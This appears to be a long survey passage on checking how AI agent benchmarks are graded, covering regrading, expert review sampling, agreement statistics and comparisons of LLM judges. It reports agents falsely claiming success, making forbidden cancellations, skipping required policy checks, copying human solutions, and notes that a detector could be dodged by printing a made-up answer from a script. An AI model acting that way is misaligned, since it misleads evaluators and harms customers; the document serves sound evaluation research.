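About 10 of the 34 unconfirmed passes on Agents' Last Exam came from tasks whose grader could not run offline, so nobody could check them. The repeated runs test the agent rather than the grade, so an inconsistent agent gives mixed results even if every verdict is right. These results therefore don't show that 77% of the passes were grading errors.

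Regrading is the most direct test of the grading code. Among the 97 tasks that allowed it, between two and nine recorded passes per agent became failures, and one or two recorded failures became passes. Sediqin and colleagues ran the regrading five times and got identical verdicts, so it is reliable, though not necessarily valid. When the original verdict and the regrade differ, someone has to inspect the run to find out which is wrong.

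The check for unearned answers usually missed answers written by a program that the agent ran. The researchers planted correct answers in runs that had passed the check. It flagged 36 of 38 when the answer had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 when a program had written it. An agent could therefore avoid being flagged by putting a made-up number in a script and printing it.

### What evaluators disclose

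Readers can rarely check for such faults themselves. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations, including the version of the grader. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, while four on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the agents or identified the exact software image of the test environment.

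Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that an extra category for agent software pulled down the agent papers' average, but without that category the average would be 0.36. The scores are rough, because one person assigned them and one score differs between the text and the table. The scores are for the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later reports of results may disclose more. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, so they recommend software that automatically records the details with each run.

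Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models, and none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the score. Most dropped these runs without showing how many there were. On SWE-bench Verified, one agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and another submitted no patch for only 4. The gap between their scores is 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and 13.3 if the evaluator leaves them out.

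### A routine for checking the grading code

1. Record whether each run reached the grader separately from whether it passed, and report the share graded. If the grader ran on 51% of the Generalist's runs on the 41 tasks too, readers could have worked out that its success rate lay somewhere between 30% and 79%. Leaving out the ungraded runs would have given about 59%, far above the 43% that Liu found by grading them.
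2. Find out why each ungraded run has no grade. Grade it from the saved end state if possible, and repeat it if the test system crashed. If the agent never produced the required output, count it as a failure.
3. Label every logged action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's, and replay golden actions in a separate copy of the environment. Kirgis and colleagues recommend also logging what the grader received, its rubric and its decision.
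4. Store the versions of the grader, the golden outputs and the environment with every score.
5. Before regrading with new code, regrade with the old code and check that it reproduces the old scores. Then publish the verdicts that changed. Stop the regrade if many replayed tool calls return something different from the original run.
6. Read some transcripts of passes and some of failures.

An abnormal ending alone is a poor reason to fail a run. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often runs ended normally with something to grade, separately from how well the agents did. On one office-work benchmark, every run of the model Kimi K2.7 with the agent software Codex CLI ended this way, but the model scored only 12 out of 100. With another program, DeepAgents, 53% of runs ended this way and the model scored 59. Counting the other runs as failures would have cut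 that score from 59 to 42.

Some benchmark teams publish what changed between versions. Terminal-Bench (2026) charted how pass rates changed on the 28 tasks it altered for version 2.1, and τ²-bench now lists results from version 2.0 separately. Comparing scores with an independent implementation can also reveal faults, but only large ones if there are few tasks. Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluation code, reports 58.0% for GPT-5 on τ²-bench's airline tasks, compared with 62.5% on the official leaderboard. With a standard error of 7 points, the two scores are compatible, but a fault that changed the score by 10 points could go unnoticed.

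*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests sampling transcripts of both passes and failures, then adding runs with tool errors, runs that nearly hit a limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Reading only the start and end of some transcripts lets reviewers cover more runs, and a missing stop signal would show at the end. The paper's worked example filters out incomplete runs before the analysis begins, so a team that copies it should count and inspect those runs first.

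Passes deserve checking even when the result is welcome. Arize, which sells evaluation software, describes how Marius Buleandra of Anthropic tested a new model that seemed to beat its predecessor by nine points at data analysis. The transcripts showed that the new model tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software.

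## Having experts review a sample of runs

Reading transcripts helps to check the grading code, but it can also be a way of grading, in which an expert examines a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Experts can judge whether code is easy to maintain or a report is clear, which a string comparison can't do, but they may need an hour for one run. Evaluators therefore usually have them review a sample, so the result depends on which runs are sampled as well as on how well the experts judge them.

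### What experts find that tests miss

In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the project developers' tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged that all 15, including four that had passed the tests, needed substantial extra work before the project could merge them.

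| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

The two columns are similar except in the first row, so patches that passed the tests had the other faults about as often as patches that failed. Four patches are too few to support a stronger conclusion. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a whole task.

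METR's March 2026 study, in which four maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written patches, was larger and had better controls. The maintainers came from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), and the agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch and gave a reason if not, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. The main result covers only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted all others as rejected. This seems fair, because the maintainers also reviewed 31 patches from 27 tasks that had failed the tests, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

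METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness by having them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided every model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would score 50%. The adjusted merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

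Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good patches that the maintainers rejected, but it assumes that they never accepted a bad one. That acceptance rate also comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 16 and 29 points. METR left this uncertainty out of its calculations, but a substantial gap remains across the whole interval. The results for single projects are less certain. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, but only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so that person's standards may explain part of the difference.

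The agents had no chance to revise their patches, so the study measures how often a patch is ready to merge on first submission. METR doesn't claim that the agents are incapable of mergeable work, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

Models that lead on benchmarks can also fall short of an employer's standard for its staff. Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

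*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that outputs from the two top-scoring models in an earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied an average of 65% of rubric items. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every one of the outputs if a person had submitted them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and the report existed would have passed this work. Epoch AI drops tasks that models have learned to do, such as making a basic chart, so the averages don't show how much of its work models can handle.

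### Running a review

The evaluator first has to choose the question that reviewers will answer. "Is the booking correct?" and "Would you let this agent serve customers?" can get different answers about the same run. If both matter, reviewers should answer them separately. The review itself can then follow these steps:

1. Write a rubric that says what counts as a failure on each item, with an example.
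2. Have two reviewers try it on about 20 runs that won't count. Discuss their disagreements, clarify the rubric and then freeze it.
3. Draw the sample by a fixed rule.
4. Remove the agent's name and the automated verdict, and shuffle the runs so that no reviewer sees all of one agent's work together.
5. Give reviewers the task, the transcript and a list of changes to the end state.
6. Have at least two people independently grade the same part of the sample.
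7. Save their original grades and reasons, and calculate how often they agreed. Only then have a third expert settle the differences.

An expert and someone who understands evaluation should write the rubric together. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues spent 12 weeks observing a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts struggled to design criteria because they knew little about AI, and the developers worked on the criteria with them.

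*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), which examines how agents damage correct work after a false accusation, sets out a protocol much like the one above. Two experts independently grade 60 runs, chosen to cover every type of task and outcome, without seeing the agents' names or the automated results. A third expert reads both sets of reasons before settling a disagreement. When expert time is short, the experts can grade fewer items in common. For *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax questions, all three reviewers graded 20 of the 101 statements in the sample.

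Reviewers who know the automated verdict may look for reasons to agree with it, so it is important to hide it until they have graded the answer. Their opinion of the verdict is also useful, and an evaluator can collect it by showing them the verdict afterwards. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), reviewers wrote their own rubric and graded each answer before seeing the automated rubric and grade, then compared these with their own. Blinding is rarely complete, however. METR acknowledges that its maintainers could have recognised a patch their project had merged, or guessed from the style that a model had written one.

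The evidence reviewers should see depends on the purpose of the review. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts graded 100 runs using exactly the information an LLM judge received, including the database changes. This is the right design for checking whether the judge interprets the evidence as people do. It can't show whether the judge has too little evidence, because the reviewers would be missing the same information. To check that, reviewers need the full transcript and access to the end state.

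Evaluators should measure agreement on the grades experts gave before discussing the runs, because discussion removes disagreements. They should also mark the runs on which the experts disagreed, even after a third expert has settled the grade. An automated grader that contradicts the final grade on one of these runs has made a less serious error than one that contradicts a unanimous verdict.

### Random and stratified samples

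In a simple random sample, every run has the same chance of selection, so the success rate in the sample directly estimates the success rate in the whole set. But if the automated grader passes 80% of runs, a random sample of 100 will contain only about 20 that it failed, which is too few for a good estimate of how often its fail verdicts are wrong. A stratified sample avoids this by drawing a fixed number of runs from each group, for example 50 passes and 50 fails.

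In a stratified sample, each reviewed run must be weighted by the number of runs it represents. Suppose the grader passed 800 of 1,000 runs and failed 200, and experts review 50 from each group. They find that 5 of the passes were really failures and 10 of the fails were really successes. Each reviewed pass represents 16 runs (800/50) and each reviewed fail represents 4 (200/50), so the 5 false passes represent 80 runs and the 10 false fails represent 40.

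| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 55/100 = 55% | 760/1,000 = 76% |
| False-pass rate | 5/45 = 11% | 80/240 = 33% |
| False-fail rate | 10/55 = 18% | 40/760 = 5% |

The unweighted figures are badly wrong because runs the grader failed make up half the sample but only a fifth of the whole set. They make the grader look too strict, although its main fault is passing a third of the runs that should fail. The weighted figures are correct on average but can be imprecise. One more false pass in the sample would raise the estimated false-pass rate from 33% to 38%.

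Evaluators can also stratify by task type, by agent or by score. The *SteuerLLM* paper ranked each model's answers by score and divided them into three equal groups, so that the review covered poor, middling and good answers. The evaluator has to record how many runs each group contains and sample at random within it. If the experts review only runs that look suspicious, weighting cannot correct the estimate, because the other runs had no chance of selection.

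### How many runs to review

Suppose experts review 100 randomly chosen runs and find no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 3%, so a failure rate of 3% is still plausible. In general, if experts find no failures in n runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as roughly 3/n.

The same arithmetic gives the chance that a sample contains a rare failure. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, a sample of 50 has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one example.

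| Runs reviewed | Highest plausible failure rate if experts find none | Chance of including a failure that occurs in 1% of runs | Margin of error for an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% | ±14 points |
| 50 | 5.8% | 39% | ±11 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% | ±8 points |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Over 99.9% | ±2 points |

A very small sample can establish little. In METR's August study, none of the four patches that passed the tests was mergeable, but the true share could still have been as high as 53%. That is compatible with the March study, in which maintainers would have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, after the adjustment.

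The figures in the table are for independent runs, but runs of the same task often fail for the same reason. If a sample of n runs has m runs per task, and verdicts on runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ, the sample carries about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. With five runs of each of 20 tasks and a correlation of 0.6, 100 reviews give about as much information as reviews of 29 independent runs. If other tasks are available, experts should review one run of each of many tasks instead.

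The table also assumes that experts recognise every failure they see. If they miss a quarter of failures, the chance of finding the rare failure in 50 runs falls from 39% to 31%.

Finding rare but serious failures by reviewing random runs takes a lot of expert time. A program can instead search every transcript for a known sign of trouble, such as two refunds to one customer, and pass the matches to an expert. The program will find only what somebody thought to look for, so a smaller random sample is still worth reviewing for unexpected failures.

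### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers who pass almost everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the runs. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers grade the same 100 runs and each passes 90. They both pass 85 runs and both fail 5, so they agree on 90%. If each had passed 90% of the runs at random, both would have passed a run 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would have failed it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Each reviewer failed 10 runs, but only 5 of those were the same, so they often disagree about what counts as a failure. If each had passed half the runs, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

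Real reviews of agents show the same effect. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI read the actions and screenshots of agents that operate a computer, and a second annotator independently labelled 30% of three agents' runs. The chance agreement in the table follows from the other two figures:

| Agent | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
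| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | About 90% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | About 81% | 0.88 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | About 53% | 0.77 |

The annotators agreed most often on OpenCUA-72B's runs, but kappa is higher for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Almost all of OpenCUA-72B's runs must have received the same verdict, which made agreement by chance more likely.

Some researchers think kappa understates agreement when one verdict dominates, so they use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two reviewers who each passed 90 of 100 runs, AC1 is 0.88, twice the kappa. *GRADUS* (2026) reports AC1 for an audit of agent tasks. On airline tasks, annotators agreed 81% of the time about whether a task was correct (AC1 of 0.79) but 59% of the time about whether it was realistic (AC1 of 0.40). The choice of statistic can make the same reviewers look mediocre or excellent, so evaluators should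 also publish the raw agreement and the number of runs each reviewer passed.

Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also works with more than two reviewers and with scores on a scale. In *Counsel* (2026), people assessed LLM judges' verdicts on agent runs, with three people labelling some of the batches. Their alpha was about 0.78, which is good for such a complicated task.

How often experts agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses rubrics made up of objective checks, such as whether a computed value is within a tolerance. Human experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of verdicts. For *GDPval* (2025), experts ranked unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation, which took over an hour per comparison. They agreed with each other 71% of the time.

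Breaking a broad question into objective items is therefore the most reliable way to raise agreement, but it also reduces the need for experts. *MKA*'s automated grader agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time, against 57.6% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.91. A team with rubrics like these could use experts mainly to check the automated grader and otherwise have them answer questions that can't be broken into such items. One such question is "Would you merge this patch?" METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted.

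### How reviewers err

Experts can disagree so much that their ratings carry little information. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) had experts rate agents' plans for a lung cancer study, some written with the help of extra packaged instructions. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly, was negative for overall quality. This means that ratings of the same plan varied at least as much as ratings varied between plans. The average benefit of the instructions was also smaller than the typical disagreement between two experts. A large enough sample could detect a small benefit, but only if the ratings tracked quality. The researchers suggest training reviewers on examples and scoring factual correctness separately from the choice of methods.

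Averaging several reviewers' scores helps if their errors are random. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), senior diabetes clinicians rated written advice to patients. The intraclass correlation was 0.27 for a single clinician and 0.53 for the average of three. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of k reviewers, each with reliability r, is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). It reproduces the 0.53 and implies that reaching 0.75 would take about eight clinicians. Improving the rubric would probably cost less than hiring that many. The clinicians were least consistent about clinical accuracy, at 0.09, although it sounds like the most objective quality they rated. Perhaps nearly all the answers were accurate, which would leave few real differences for them to agree on.

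Averaging doesn't help when experts hold different principles. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found poor reliability among three mental health experts who rated AI answers, with the worst agreement on safety-related items. For professional boundaries and ethical disclaimers, alpha was −0.20, worse than chance. When one expert scored an answer high, others consistently scored it low, because they disagreed about what an AI system should do for someone in distress. Averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them held. The organisation has to choose the standard before the review, just as an airline has to decide whether its agent may use a loophole in the ticket policy. This study and the diabetes study both looked at written answers, and experts could disagree less about agent runs when they have a database to inspect.

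One reviewer's standards can also change during the work. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition, seven of them in one long evening. He tracked his scores with a script, which showed that his standard had slipped by three quarters of a level. This is one person's experience with reports, not agent runs, but most reviews cover many more than eight items. Experts in the study by Szymanski and colleagues also complained of fatigue with repetitive tasks, though the study did not measure its effect on accuracy.

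In March, METR tested whether maintainers became stricter or more lenient as they saw more patches for the same tasks. METR estimated that the merge rate changed by 1.6 percentage points per round, with a standard error of 3.7 points. It found no evidence of a shift, but a shift of several points per round is still possible.

Clinical researchers treat drift as a routine problem. In *ADAPTS* (2026), a study of automated symptom ratings from interviews, human raters attended weekly calibration sessions, and a senior clinician re-rated the most disputed recordings without seeing the earlier scores. For agent reviews, the evaluator can include a few runs twice, far apart in the order, and check whether the reviewer gives the same grade both times. Short sessions also help, as does giving each reviewer the runs in a different random order, so that any drift affects all agents about equally.

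Reviewers also miss faults that aren't visible in the material they receive. In METR's August study, some agents found the human developer's solution on GitHub, where the projects are public. A reviewer who saw only the copied patch would have had no reason to reject it. METR found the copying by checking how the agents had worked, and excluded those runs.

After finding the first cases, METR checked every other run on the affected tasks and found a few more. A team that reviews a sample should do the same when it finds something serious, because the sample may contain only one of several cases. Once reviewers know what to look for, checking the remaining runs takes much less time than a full review.

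## What each grader catches and misses on the same runs

Error rates from separate studies are hard to compare because the agents and tasks differ as well as the graders. A few studies avoid this problem by grading the same runs with several methods and checking the grades against human labels.

### One forbidden cancellation, four graders

Im compared graders on the same 2,160 customer-service runs. The runs cover 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, with agents built on GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Im and a colleague then independently labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the golden outputs or any of the graders' grades.

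One of the runs is the forbidden cancellation described earlier. Im's graders treat such a run as follows:

- The golden end state still contains the reservation, so the comparison fails the run. It doesn't show which rule the agent broke.
- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls but not the policy. It passes the run.
- The same judge with the policy document could check the request against the rules. It still passed all 11 runs of this kind that the two people confirmed.
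- A simple rule asks whether the task called for any change to the database and whether one happened. Here the answers are no and yes, so the rule fails the run and labels it a "premature commitment".

When Im ran the agents without extra safeguards, they made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs.

The judge can also fail to notice that a required action never happened. Some of Im's runs included a second model that had to approve each database change. In one run, this model rejected a legitimate order change five times because it saw only the first 800 characters of each tool result, and the order's status came at character 950. The customer never got the change. The end-state check failed the run, but the judge passed it after reading a polite conversation.

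The judge passed about 96% of all runs, which explains why it agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the golden end state only 56.2% of the time. Two verdicts from a judge that lenient would match about 90% of the time by chance. The end-state check passed only 53% of runs, and Cohen's kappa between the two graders is about 0.07, barely above chance.

### Converting Im's error figures

Im reports false passes and false fails as shares of all runs, so they aren't yet the error rates defined at the start. A grader that always answered "success" would match the human labels on task success for 56.8% of runs, which means that the other 43.2% truly failed. The judge's false passes made up 39.9% of all runs, so its false-pass rate was 39.9/43.2, or 92%. The same conversion gives the other rates:

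| Grader | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden end state | 16% | 20% | 0 |
| Rule on database changes | 50% | 3% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 92% | 3% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge with the policy | 88% | 0% | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 30% | 23% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge with the policy | 0% | 74% | 0 |

These rates come from 120 labelled runs, weighted to represent all 2,160, so they are rough.

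The last column makes the rule look better than it is. Im counted a run among the 11 if the labellers thought the decision to change the database was wrong and the golden output expected no change. The rule fails every run with an unexpected change, so it was certain to catch all 11. It caught only 24 of the 53 runs in which the labellers found the decision wrong. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change, but the agent got the content or the timing wrong.

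GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, was a better judge but still passed more than half of the forbidden changes. About a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, but its false passes and false fails almost cancelled out, so its verdicts would give a success rate of 56.7%, compared with the true rate of 56.8%. When given the policy document, it caught every forbidden change but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the labellers considered correct in every respect, a problem that testing it only on known violations would not have revealed.

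The golden end state was the most accurate grader overall, but it failed a fifth of the successful runs.

Im also asked whether the agent had complied with the policy. A grader that always answered "compliant" would have matched the labels on 68.8% of runs. The four main graders all did worse, matching them on 59.5% to 67.2%. This is partly a problem with the labels, because the two people's kappa on this question was 0.31, even after a meeting to clarify the criterion. They settled their remaining disagreements by discussion. They agreed to judge compliance by the final state, so an agent that broke a rule and then corrected the mistake counted as compliant. The results are too uncertain to rank the graders on compliance, and Im doesn't try to.

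### Rules and judges on web tasks

On web tasks, golden outputs have mostly erred by rejecting good work. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks, with tasks involving shopping sites, forums and office software, among others. They compared the labels with the verdicts of the benchmarks' own rules and of 12 LLM judges. A second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of the runs both labelled.

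The rules had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of 55.9%, so they marked 44% of the successful runs as failures. For example, an agent asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine correctly named Acadia National Park, but it failed because it answered in a full sentence and the rule required the name alone.

GPT-4o was the most precise judge, with a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1% when it received a text outline of the final page. About 30% of the runs it passed had failed, according to the experts. The experts judged an average of about 27% of runs successful on the three benchmarks for which the paper lists success rates. If that holds for the whole set, the judge passed about 13% of all failed runs, and the rules passed about 4%.

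This is far below the 92% for Im's judge. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. When a web agent fails, it often stops visibly short of the goal, but a forbidden cancellation looks like a successful one unless the grader knows the rules.

Many of the judge's errors came from accepting the agent's account of events. One agent had to open the item in the second row and second column. It opened one in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge described it as purchased.

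These errors affect comparisons between agents as well as their scores, as the success rates on WebArena show:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Two graders with opposite biases can agree on a wrong ranking. Lù and colleagues point out that the rules wrongly rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o. The judge ranks them the same way, even though it overstates every success rate in the table and the rules understate them all.

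The experts also marked runs in which the agent took an unnecessary action that could have had side effects, such as buying extra products. In the paper's tests of four settings, GPT-4o mini found between 32% and 76% of these runs, but its precision was 6.5–7.2%, so about 13 of every 14 warnings were false alarms. The published recall figures are consistent with 72 such runs among the 1,106 test runs, or 6.5%. If that is right, flagging runs at random would have been about as precise. A stronger judge might do better, but these results don't support relying on a judge for side effects when a program can compare the state before and after the run.

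### Newer judges on phone tasks

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges than that study used, on 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones. Two to four graduate students labelled each run, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time before discussion. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with up to 48 screenshots from each run, matched the final labels on 90.9% of runs. The judging method from *AgentRewardBench* matched them on 82.8% to 89.3%, depending on the model.

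The two studies aren't directly comparable, because accuracy and precision are different measures and precision depends on the share of runs that succeed. A judge that wrongly grades 9% of successes and 9% of failures would have a precision of 92% on the phone runs, 53% of which succeeded, but about 79% on a set in which 27% succeed. A precision of 79% would still be clearly better than that of the earlier judges.

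Giving the judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points. Elaborate methods added little, and when both used GPT-5-mini, the simple judge was at least as accurate as a more complicated one that used six times as many tokens.

Phone screenshots show much of what the agent changed, and the judge doesn't need to know a company's policy to decide whether an alarm is set. The results are good evidence that a current model can judge whether visible, ordinary tasks are complete. They don't contradict Im's finding about forbidden changes, because the phone study didn't test those separately.

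### False claims of success

The 616 runs in Advani's τ²-bench data where the agent falsely claimed success are a harder test, because the agent's closing message contains the very claim the judge must check. Advani had five models judge a sample of these runs mixed with true successes. Their scores are given as AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. No combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.65.

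The agent's wording explains part of this. Among runs that failed the task, three of the judges rated those with confident closing messages as more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. A team that used such a judge to choose between agents would tend to favour the one that hides its failures. Removing the closing message from the transcript raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.64.

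Advani found the same failure on AppWorld, where coding agents handle tasks such as payments and shopping. The judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, with no conversation, and tended to treat long sequences as success even when no call had changed anything. GPT-4o's best AUROC was 0.54, reached when the prompt told it that calls that only read data can't complete a task that requires a change.

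A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better on τ²-bench, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. Reviewing the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of these runs were false alarms, so the classifier is useful for choosing which runs a person should inspect. But it needs training runs that have already been graded against a golden end state, and it works poorly when trained on airline tasks and used on retail ones.

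### Skipped checks behind a correct end state

A golden end state catches both false claims and forbidden changes, but it misses rule violations that don't affect the final state. Suppose an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel a reservation she says she made this morning. The agent cancels it without looking up the booking date, and the customer happens to be telling the truth. The database matches the golden state, so the run passes, even though the agent would also have canceled for a customer who was lying.

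*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens on a corrected version of τ²-bench's airline tasks. The researchers used a language model to turn the written policy into code that checks each database change. For every change in a transcript, their program runs this code to see what information the policy requires, then looks for an earlier tool call that supplied it. If there is no such call and the final database is correct, the run is a near miss.

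Six models each made 200 runs. Near misses made up between 8% and 17% of the runs in which the agent changed the database. Those runs include failures, so the rate among passing runs that changed the database must be higher. Qwen2.5-72b, for example, changed the database in 144 runs but passed only about 78 of its 200 runs. In the near misses, agents most often skipped checking that a new flight was available before moving a customer to it.

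The method depends on the code that searches the transcripts being correct. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that code, the results matched one researcher's labels perfectly on about 400 runs. With code from GPT-5.1-Codex, most of the reported near misses were false alarms because the search had missed calls.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) finds that, in passing runs, an ordinary agent skipped a required check before 25.4% of individual database changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks. The 27–78% that Cao, Driouich and Thomas found covers a wider range of violations. The three sets of figures measure different things, so the differences between them don't mean that the researchers disagree.

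An evaluator can expose many skipped checks without reading transcripts by adding a second version of the task in which the customer lies. If the reservation is really three days old, an agent that skips the check will cancel the reservation, and the run will fail because its end state doesn't match the golden one.

### Judges that receive subgoals

Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) got far better results from an LLM judge in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*. They turned each task's golden information into a list of short subgoals, such as "Agent should cancel reservation K1NW8N." GPT-4.1 then used the transcript to judge separately whether the agent had achieved each one. Its kappa with human labels was between 0.71 and 0.93 for four agents on τ²-bench airline tasks, and between 0.60 and 0.94 on ToolSandbox, a set of phone-assistant tasks.

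By comparison, Im's figures imply a kappa of about 0.05 between the GPT-4.1-mini judge and the human labels on task success. Switching to GPT-4.1, the model Chong and colleagues used, raises it only to about 0.15, so the choice of model doesn't explain the gap. The obvious explanation is that only one of the judges had golden information.

Two experiments gave the same judge the same work with and without golden information. In one, Advani added the full task specification to the prompt and concluded that judges have the information they need but fail to use it. That conclusion compares Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC of 0.63 with the specification to the 0.64 it reached without the closing message. Adding the specification to the ordinary prompt raised Claude's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.63 and GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.53, but didn't change Llama 3.3's. With about 200 runs, differences this small could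 be due to chance. Golden information may have helped slightly, but the judges still performed poorly.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) had six judges score lists of tool calls that models wrote in response to requests, and compared their scores with those of a program that had the correct calls. As the requests became more ambiguous, agreement with the program fell 1.5 times as fast for judges without the correct calls as for judges with them. On the hardest requests, agreement was only 77–82% for all six. But giving judges the correct calls lowered overall agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues suggest that these two judges relied too heavily on the correct calls. That only partly explains the drop, because the program's scores were based on the same calls, so relying on them should have raised agreement unless the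 judges applied them differently.

Golden information alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the high kappas. The narrower question probably matters too, because a grader can see in the transcript whether the agent cancelled a particular reservation, but to answer "Did the agent succeed?" it must also work out what success would have been. Rabinovich and colleagues similarly asked a language model directly whether earlier tool calls had supplied a specific piece of information, and it found between 71% and 100% of the near misses that a person had labelled.

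Chong and colleagues also measured agreement in a way that makes their results look better. They counted a subgoal as agreement whenever the human annotator found it ambiguous. The annotators and the model judged the same subgoals, so a missing or mistaken subgoal would not have shown up as a disagreement. Each kappa also rests on only 27 to 42 subgoals. Errors accumulate over a run. If the judge has an independent 95% chance of being right about each of four subgoals, it gets all four right only 81% of the time.

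A direct test would be to give a judge subgoals for Im's 120 labelled runs and compare its verdicts on whole runs with the labels. The test would be cheap, since Im spent about three dollars judging those runs with GPT-4.1, with and without the policy.

A team that uses subgoals should include prohibitions, such as "Agent should not cancel the reservation", because a list of things to achieve doesn't cover forbidden extra actions. It should also compare end states separately, since Chong and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can't detect a database change that the transcript doesn't show.

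### Behaviours and graders

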